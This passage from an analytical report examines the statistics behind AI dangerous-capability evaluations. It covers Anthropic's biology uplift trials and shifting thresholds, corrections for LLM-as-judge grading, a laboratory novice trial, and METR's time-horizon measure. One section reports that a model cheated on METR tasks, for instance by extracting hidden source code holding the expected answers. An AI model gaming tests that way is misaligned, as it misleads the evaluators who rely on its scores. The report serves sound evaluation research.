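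For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and reported the highest score on each automated test. This reduces the chance of missing a capability, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A comparison between two models is fair only if the developer tested a similar number of versions of each. Anthropic ran the virology tests on only one version of Mythos 5, so part of the drop from 0.81 to 0.77 could come from the change in method.

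### A percentile as a reference

For the sequence test, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Since 2018, Dyno has given 57 specialists two to three hours to study a small set of measurements, predict how other sequences would behave, and design better ones. Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use and eight attempts. The sequences are unpublished, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. Mythos Preview's average score beat the specialists' 90th percentile on prediction and their 75th on design, but did not beat the best specialist on either.

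A percentile is a rank among the people who took the test. It doesn't show how far apart two performances are, or whether the gap would matter to someone making a weapon. It is also uncertain, because with only 57 people, a score at the 75th percentile of the sample could be anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of all such specialists. The reference may also be changing over time, since a specialist tested in 2018 had no AI assistant.

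The best specialist's score tends to rise as more people take the test. If each specialist tried once, that score is also partly luck, whereas the model's average over eight attempts evens luck out. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variance in the specialists' scores, and those scores follow a bell curve. To match the best of 57 single attempts on average, a model would then need the ability of about the best specialist in 1,700. A developer that waited for a model to pass this benchmark would be waiting for ability well beyond that of a typical top specialist.

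In June, Anthropic added two measures that separate recent models better, but kept the benchmarks tied to the original measures. This makes the results comparable with earlier cards and avoids choosing a threshold after seeing the scores. Mythos 5 again passed the 75th percentile on both parts, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best specialist.

### The virology protocol trials

In the trials that counted most for the higher level in the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cards, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Deloitte Consulting designed the trials and their scoring. According to Anthropic, graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 *critical failures*, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic stresses that there is a significant gap between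 writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

| Group | Size | Days available | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | 3 | not in the card's text |
| With Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |
| Earlier trial, with Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Earlier trial, internet only | 11 people | 4 | not in the card's text |

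Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The five runs without a human had between three and five.

Secondary sources supply some of the missing figures. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the card, repeats the averages of 4.3 and 6.6 and adds that the share of rubric points earned ranged from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, puts the internet-only group at 11.6 critical failures. That figure calls for some caution because the same page gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6, while the card gives 6.6.

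Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but a control group can only use the internet as it is now. If today's search engines help people more than those of 2023 did, the trial understates uplift by that definition. The procedure also included no group of specialists, so the limit of 1.8 failures is a judgement about what would be worrying, not a measured human score.

That limit is fairly new. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of growing capability. Anthropic lowered the limit to 1.8 in the Opus 4.6 card after further analysis and expert advice, arguing that this better reflects the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old limit but is well above the new one. The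 April card mentions only the new limit.

The new limit may well be better, because a protocol with four critical failures is useless as written if any one of them ruins the procedure. But someone who read only the April card would not learn that the model had reached a level its developer once considered important.

### Do these verdicts hold up?

Checking the verdict on Mythos Preview requires the spread of the 12 scores, which the card's text doesn't give. The scores average 4.3 critical failures, the best is two, and Anthropic reports that all but two protocols had at least four. If every score is a whole number, these figures put the standard deviation between about 0.9 and 2.5 failures.

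With the largest possible spread, the 95% interval for the average runs from 2.7 to 5.9 failures. With the smallest, it runs from 3.7 to 4.9. Both intervals lie entirely above the limit of 1.8, which is a fixed number and adds no uncertainty, so Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not reach the limit still holds. But both intervals include the old limit of 4.5, so under that limit the result would have been inconclusive and the test would not have ruled the capability out.

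The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less certain, because both averages are uncertain. The difference is 2.3 failures. If both groups had a standard deviation of 2, the interval would run from 0.5 to 4.1, and the trial would have shown that Mythos Preview helped more. If the Opus 4.6 group's standard deviation were 4, the interval would run from −0.7 to 5.3, and the trial would not have shown a difference. Anthropic writes only that the protocols were better "on average" than those with Opus 4.6, and claims a significant difference only from the internet-only group. If the wiki's 11.6 is right, the claim about the internet-only group would hold for almost any plausible spread.

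Trial conditions matter about as much as the choice of model. Participants with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, and no calculation could separate the effect of the extra day from that of the model. Outsiders could work out how much of such a difference could be due to chance only if the cards included each participant's score, or at least each group's average and standard deviation.

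Another trial in the Opus 4.6 card has a similar problem. Anthropic split twenty biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a group without it, and asked them to devise new laboratory workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic also reports no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But a trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.3 standard deviations, so Anthropic could have missed a considerable improvement.

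### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM, the August 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, would close several of these gaps. A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each of its 28 criteria. For reporting a model's score, half a point requires a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval with its level stated. A full point also requires the number of runs, and the figures must appear in the text, a table or a clearly labelled chart.

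For a human reference, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications to earn half a point on the first criterion. A second criterion gives half a point for summary statistics, such as the average. A full point also requires the uncertainty of those statistics and any important differences between the human test and the model's. The developer's own report must include all of this, even if someone else measured the reference, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place.

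By these rules, the cards' entries for the Virology Capabilities Test miss the minimum on the first criterion, because they state the experts' average of 22.1% but not how many experts there were. They get only half a point on the second, because they leave out the uncertainty and the fact that each expert answered only questions in their own field.

Anthropic does report intervals elsewhere. In the June card, it gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 on an index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Mythos Preview's best version scored 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Because Anthropic reports both intervals, readers can calculate one for the difference, which runs from about −3 to 7 if the errors are independent. So Mythos 5 is not clearly ahead on the index, although Anthropic writes that it advances the frontier. The interval for the difference would be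 narrower if both models took the same tests.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming, which developers now rely on most. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn every point and still draw the wrong conclusion from a bad test.

### When the tests no longer separate models

By February, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests for the higher level, so those tests were no longer useful for ruling out a capability. Anthropic has since relied mainly on expert judgement, small trials and comparisons with earlier models.

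Some of this evidence is stronger than it looks. Anthropic would have considered it possible that Mythos Preview had reached CB-2 if at least a third of the expert red-teamers, and no fewer than three, had given it the highest rating for uplift. There were more than a dozen red-teamers, and none did. If there were 13 and they judged independently, then at 95% confidence at most about 21% of such experts would give the highest rating, which is well below a third. The ratings may even be too high, since one expert cautioned that people find a model most helpful in fields where they can't spot its errors.

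The trials of attack planning provide weaker evidence. Ten biologists worked with Mythos Preview, and none produced a plan that graders judged both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams of three, and every plan had critical gaps. Zero successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and zero in five with a rate of up to 45%. By this count, the Mythos 5 trial was less informative, although Mythos 5 is the more capable model.

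A harmless exercise gave the clearest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show that the specialists had an advantage to begin with. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured that.

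Anthropic also uses staff surveys to judge whether its models can automate AI research. None of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on better tools. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with staff, as happened with the previous model. Such discussions are a reasonable way to clear up misunderstandings, but if they focus on people who gave the alarming answer, they can only lower the count. The staff also share an employer and much of their information, so their 18 answers provide less evidence than 18 independent opinions would.

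Even if Anthropic's conclusions are right, these evaluations arguably now provide little assurance. Part of the confidence comes from the fact that the last model turned out to be acceptable and the new one doesn't seem much more capable, but this argument is weakest when a model is much more capable. A survey in which most employees say a model couldn't do a junior researcher's job is also poor evidence of safety, because if even a quarter of them thought it could, there would be a substantial chance that they were right. When much of the case on biological weapons depends on a written trial near its limit, outsiders need enough detail to review the trial.

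Anthropic weighs the evidence as a whole because Mythos 5 did very well on tasks that are easy to score but seldom produced new ideas, and it tended to carry out flawed plans instead of challenging them. In Anthropic's experience, models do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the most out of them takes expertise in both science and language models. A single score can also mislead. Applying the 0.80 limit mechanically would have counted the score of 0.77 as a reason to think Mythos 5 less dangerous than its predecessor.

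For CB-1, Anthropic sensibly assumes that a new model has the capability unless there is compelling evidence that it doesn't, and adds the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

The definition of CB-2 had changed in the meantime. In April, it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to develop new weapons. Anthropic wrote then that many models already met a very literal reading of those words, and that it would probably revise them. By June, the definition covered only models that could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise its chances of success. This doesn't meet the newer definition, though it sounds like significant help. Anthropic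 still added a safeguard to the public version, Fable 5, by restricting its access to advanced biology.

When a developer weighs all its evidence together, outsiders can't tell what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For example, the developer could discount any test result, however high, because models do worse in practice than on tests. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what findings would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. For CB-2, a developer could commit to treating the threshold as crossed if, in a large enough trial, generalists with the model match specialists without it, within a stated tolerance.

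## How are scores checked against measured outcomes?

Anthropic's virology trials scored written protocols, and a protocol that reads well can still fail in the laboratory. Finding out how well a test score predicts the real outcome requires measuring that outcome. Engineers have the same problem with computer simulations, so before they rely on a simulation of heat flow in an engine, for example, they compare its results with an experiment. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out a method for this in its standard V&V 20, first published in 2009.

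### Prediction minus measurement

The method starts with the *comparison error*,

E = S − D,

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Suppose an evaluator predicts from a written test that 20% of novices with a model's help will complete a laboratory task. In a trial, 8 of 50 do, or 16%, so E is 4 points. Several kinds of error can contribute to it.

| Term | In engineering | In an AI evaluation |
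|---|---|---|
| Modelling error | The equations leave out something that matters | The test leaves out part of the real task, such as manual skill |
| Numerical error | The computer solves the equations only approximately | The test has a limited number of questions and runs |
| Input error | The simulation uses a wrong value, such as a material's stiffness | The evaluator misjudges how people will use the model, or how often a grader errs |
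| Measurement error | The instruments in the experiment are imperfect | The trial has few participants, or misjudges who succeeded |

The evaluator wants to know the modelling error, but observes only the total. The *validation uncertainty* describes how large the rest could be:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

Suppose the numerical and input errors together give the prediction a standard uncertainty of 4 points. A trial with 50 people has a standard uncertainty of 5.2 points, which brings the validation uncertainty to 6.5 points. The comparison error of 4 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to who happened to take part. But an opposite error in the trial could also be offsetting a large modelling error. At 95% confidence, the modelling error could be anywhere from −9 to 17 points, so the evaluator can't attribute the 4 points to the written test or consider the test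 validated.

E divided by u_val is the zeta score that laboratories use. A small trial makes u_val large, which again makes agreement easy. V&V 20 sets no pass mark. An evaluator who wants to claim that the test predicts outcomes within a tolerance needs an equivalence test. If E is several times larger than u_val, there is probably a real modelling error, provided u_val includes all the important sources of uncertainty.

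Most dangerous-capability evaluations can't be checked this way because they don't produce an S. A score of 44% on troubleshooting questions isn't a prediction of how many novices will succeed in a laboratory, so no trial could contradict it.

### Correcting an automated grader

The same comparison applies to grading. Evaluators often use a language model to grade long answers, and can compare its grades (S) with those of human experts (D). The grader's errors are described by its *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it fails.

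Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and passes 30% of a model's answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are good, it passes 180 of them. It also wrongly passes 120 of the 800 bad ones, which makes 300 in total. The true pass rate is therefore 20%. The formula used earlier for AILuminate's grader, with a false-positive rate of 15%, gives the same result:

(0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.15/0.75 = 20%.

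Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the model's ability. This grader overstates true pass rates below 60% and understates those above, so it makes weak models look more dangerous than they are and strong models less dangerous. For example, it would give a model with a true pass rate of 90% a score of only 82.5%.

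The evaluator has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. Suppose people grade a separate random sample of 200 answers and find 40 good and 160 bad. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the contributions to the variance are:

- 0.30 × 0.70/1,000 = 0.00021 from the automatic grades
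- 0.80² × 0.85 × 0.15/160 = 0.00051 from the specificity
- 0.20² × 0.90 × 0.10/40 = 0.00009 from the sensitivity

Dividing the square root of the sum by 0.75 gives a standard error of 3.8 points, so the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 12.6% to 27.4%. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the interval would run from 16.2% to 23.8%. Using the automatic grader on more answers reduces only the first contribution.

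Bootstrapping can also do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to decide which pairs of peer-review comments are similar. It estimates the classifier's sensitivity from 70 pairs and its specificity from 94, and redraws both rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. When the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative result, which the paper replaces with zero.

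That problem matters for dangerous capabilities because success is often rare. With 85% specificity, the grader would pass 15% of answers if none were good and 15.75% if 1% were. To detect that 0.75-point difference, the evaluator would need about 9,000 human-graded bad answers just to estimate the specificity precisely enough. Having people check every answer the grader passes, plus a sample of those it fails, takes much less work.

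### Human graders make mistakes too

Lee and colleagues treat the human grades as the truth and assume that people resolve disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. If the human graders instead wrongly failed 5% of good answers and wrongly passed 5% of bad ones, they would pass 23% of the answers in the example, although only 20% are good. If their mistakes were independent of the automated grader's, its sensitivity would appear to be 77% instead of 90%, mostly because people had passed some bad answers that it rightly failed. Correcting the automated grader's observed 30% pass rate with the apparent error rates would give 23%, the human graders' pass rate.

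The correction leads back to the human pass rate regardless of how people's mistakes are related to the automated grader's. If fluent but wrong answers fool both, the two will agree more often. High agreement therefore shows that the automated grader can replace people, but not that either is right.

Having two people grade the same answers reveals only the mistakes they don't share. Two graders who each make independent mistakes on 5% of answers will disagree on 9.5%. To find shared mistakes, the evaluator needs answers whose quality is known in some other way, for example because a laboratory has already tried the procedure.

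### A few human grades and many automatic ones

If people have to grade 200 answers anyway, the evaluator could report the results from those grades alone. In the example, they give an interval from 14.5% to 25.5%, which is narrower than the corrected interval from 1,000 automatic grades. The correction uses the human grades only to estimate the automatic grader's error rates, not to measure the model's performance directly.

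*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both. It takes the automatic pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the automatic grades exceeded the human ones on the 200 answers. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it according to whether the automated grader was more generous on the large sample than on the human-graded one. The better the grader, the larger the adjustment. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of each method. Applied to the example, their formulas produce these intervals:

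| Method | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 automatic grades, uncorrected | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| The same, corrected with error rates from 200 human grades | 12.6% to 27.4% |
| 200 human grades alone | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| PPI | 14.3% to 25.7% |
| PPI++ | 15.6% to 24.4% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the true value of 20%. Of the other methods, PPI++ does best, with about the same precision as 311 human grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data but estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together by maximum likelihood.

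The saving in human grades is modest, and many graders are too weak for the simple correction to save any. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with a known answer key. Even with unlimited automatic grades, the correction would need fewer human grades than direct human grading in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would take four times as many human grades as direct human grading. When most answers are right, a grader can judge most of them correctly by passing nearly everything and still be poor at spotting the wrong ones.

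People should also grade a random sample of answers. An evaluator who instead checks the answers that a model seems least sure of has to weight the results to correct for that selection. Choi and colleagues sorted answers into groups by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 for human grading. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they drew equally from every group.

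### Reusing a grader's error rates

PPI needs new human grades for every model, whereas the simple correction can reuse old ones, even if the new model passes far more often, as long as the grader's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this the simple correction's main advantage. Reusing grades would save a lot of expert time when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor.

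Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can go wrong. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Gemma 3 12B truly scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. The automated grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. The sum of its sensitivity and specificity, minus one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. (A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.)

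| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its interval did not reveal the error. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval doesn't contain the true value. In a safety evaluation, an error like the shared correction's could make a more capable new model look far weaker than the old one. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's quality separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, and weakening the claim if the grader is poor or treats the models differently. This check requires human grades for both models, which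 reduces the saving.

### When nobody's grades can count as the truth

An evaluator without trustworthy human grades might ask several AI models to grade each answer and use the majority grade. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, such grades cannot narrow the range of possible true pass rates. Even if every grader passes 30% of the answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the grades may be unrelated to the truth. Older statistical methods avoid this problem by assuming that graders make independent mistakes, but AI models share training data and can learn the same misconceptions.

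The evaluator can make progress by setting a minimum for the grader's quality. If the sensitivity is *at least* *a* and the specificity *at least* *b*, and the grader passes a share *w* of the answers, the true rate lies between

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*,

cut off at 0 and 100%. With *w* = 30%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 85%, it lies between 17.6% and 33.3%. If the evaluator can promise only 70% for both, the range is 0% to 42.9%. More answers don't narrow these ranges, because they come from not knowing the grader's exact error rates. It does help to keep a record of which models passed each answer instead of just counting votes. In an example about labelling toxic text, that roughly halved the width of the range.

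Some methods estimate error rates without human grades by assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with repeated judgements from a model, and states that the method is more vulnerable to a wrong assumption than methods based on a human-graded sample. The minimum values for *a* and *b* also have to come from trusted graders or a measured result.

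### A written test and a laboratory trial

The laboratory trial that CSIS describes measured such results directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

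Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value after the study, but before anyone had unblinded the results.

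| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, from a statistical model fitted afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the core tasks was far from significant, and the result for growing cells just missed significance (P = 0.059). But more people with models than without them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and those with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

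Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that also allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% *credible interval* (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence.

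This interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a safety concern, but not a doubling. The trial is therefore not enough to conclude that AI doesn't help novices, or to treat the 1.4 as an established effect. Given the low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

### What the trial says about predictions

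Hong and colleagues had made predictions to plan the trial, and a companion study had collected others from biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). We can use these predictions to calculate E. The measurement uncertainty in the last column comes from the number of participants.

| Prediction | Predicted uplift, in points | Measured uplift | E | u_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
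| Core tasks, planning assumptions | 21.6 | −1.4 | 23.0 | 3.8 |
| Core tasks, experts and superforecasters | 15.0 | −1.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| Growing cells, planning assumptions | 5.0 | 13.6 | −8.6 | 7.8 |

For growing cells, the error is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about whether the prediction was right. For the core tasks, the error is four to six times the measurement uncertainty, so those predictions were wrong unless they were very uncertain.

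The trial shows that people badly underestimated how hard the tasks were. The planning assumptions put the internet-only group's success rate at 18.8% and the forecasters predicted 12%, but the actual rate was 6.6%. The trial doesn't settle whether they also overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success, because the predicted multiples, 2.1 and 2.3, both lie inside its interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

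Access to a model with an expert-level score on a written test was not enough to get most novices through the lab work. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, but 73 of the 77 people with access to models didn't complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the trial can't separate. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, while novices may not know what to ask. This would be a fault of the test as a predictor. The second is that participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image. That problem might disappear as people get used to AI, but participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

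Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, contrast this trial with a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. They take the difference as a sign that AI helps more with digital work, but warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 would not give a factor for converting written results into laboratory ones, because the people and tasks were different. According to a later analysis they cite, trials like this one understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people think.

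The trial provides a starting point for later models but can't forecast their results, because it measured only one outcome for one generation of models. Fitting a line to predict laboratory success from test scores requires at least two measured outcomes. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and a newer model would show whether laboratory success rises with written test scores.

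### Do 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes?

Checking whether evaluators state their uncertainty honestly takes many trials, although a single trial can show that a prediction was wrong. If an evaluator gives a 90% interval for each of 20 predictions, about 18 of the intervals should contain the outcome. Valentin (2026) turns this into a pass-or-fail test in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, with weather forecasts and robot positions as examples.

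The simplest check counts how many outcomes fall inside their intervals and compares the count with what chance would produce. If 90% intervals really have 90% coverage, 15 or fewer of 20 outcomes would fall inside only 4% of the time, so the evaluator fails with five or more misses. Valentin makes the test one-sided because overconfidence is the dangerous error, so intervals that are too wide always pass. The test can also include a tolerance, because with enough data even a trivial shortfall in coverage would fail. If an engineer accepts a true coverage of 85%, the evaluator fails only with seven or more misses.

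These tests detect large faults more reliably than small ones. If the intervals really contain only 70% of outcomes, the version without a tolerance detects the shortfall 76% of the time with 20 predictions and 16% with five.

Valentin calls the version with a tolerance a one-sided equivalence test, but it assumes the intervals are good enough unless the data show otherwise, so an evaluator with very few measured outcomes will nearly always pass. A safety case instead needs data that rule out coverage of 85% or less. That takes at least 19 outcomes, all inside their intervals. Intervals with a true coverage of 90% would pass this test with 19 outcomes only 14% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 280 measured outcomes, which is impractical when each one requires a trial as large as the one by Hong and colleagues.

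AI evaluations need two adjustments. One accounts for measurement error in the outcome. In the first example of this section, the prediction had a standard uncertainty of 4 points and the trial result had one of 5.2. A 90% interval based on the 4 points alone would contain the trial's result only about 68% of the time, even if the evaluator had judged the uncertainty perfectly. The interval has to use the validation uncertainty, or the check will fail honest evaluators.

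Valentin's one-sided test also ignores which end of the interval an outcome misses. He regards its insensitivity to bias as acceptable when only the stated spread matters, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation bias matters a great deal. If an evaluator consistently predicts too little danger, by half a standard uncertainty, the coverage of 90% intervals falls only from 90% to 86%, a drop that 20 outcomes would rarely reveal. But the share of outcomes above the upper end rises from 5% to 13%, so evaluators should count those misses separately. With 20 well-calibrated predictions, four or more outcomes would fall above the upper end less than 2% of the time.

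## What can be concluded when no measured reference exists?

Hong and colleagues could check predictions about novices because they had counted how many finished the laboratory tasks. For many dangerous capabilities, nobody has made such a count or even measured how well experts do on the test. Evaluators must therefore use a substitute for the reference value, and every substitute depends on an assumption that they can't check with the test.

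### Task times that nobody measured

The *time horizon* is a widely cited measure of AI ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept up to date by the evaluation non-profit METR, defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete with 50% probability. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

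The reference values are the times people take to complete the tasks. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the test, which has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR rated 31 of them as taking eight hours or more, but had timed people on only 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains how the times enter the calculation. For each model, it fits the curve

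*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve treats an estimated time exactly like a measured one. Since only the ratio *t*/*h* matters, doubling every human time would double every horizon, even though the models' answers stayed the same.

METR checked its estimates of task length on tasks that people later completed. About 80% were within a factor of 4 of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3. Under the same noise model, the average of three timed attempts would be within a factor of 1.8. The published confidence intervals cover only the choice of tasks and the variation between the model's attempts, so they leave this error out.

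Noise in the time estimates also biases the horizon, because the longest estimates are often too high. Suppose the true task lengths centre on one hour, with two-thirds of them between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours, and the estimates are as noisy as METR found. A task estimated at 16 hours then typically takes about 9 hours.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table shows how other choices affect the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the longest at the time.

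| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

In the second row, better results oddly give a shorter horizon. Without the occasional failures on very easy tasks, the curve can be steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner. All these values are inside the published 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). One of the method's main authors writes in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

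### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
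|---|---|---|
| Failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The results vary so widely because very few tasks determine where a strong model's curve reaches 50%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the informative long tasks with no data.

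Collecting more data wouldn't help the evaluator choose which row to use. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success would make sense if the shortcut also worked outside the test, but finding the answer in the test's files wouldn't.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the horizon test contributed little to it.

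A newer set of tasks followed in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times. Longer tasks help to separate strong models again, but timing people on them costs more, so adding them can make a test more dependent on estimated human times.

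The UK AI Security Institute has a similar problem, because it only estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its simulated attack on a company's network. If this estimate is as uncertain as METR's, there is an 80% chance that the true time is between 5 and 80 hours. A model that completes the attack has shown that it can do so in the simulation, however long a human would take. Only the further claim that the model did 20 hours of expert work depends on the estimate.

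### Extrapolating from tasks that people have done

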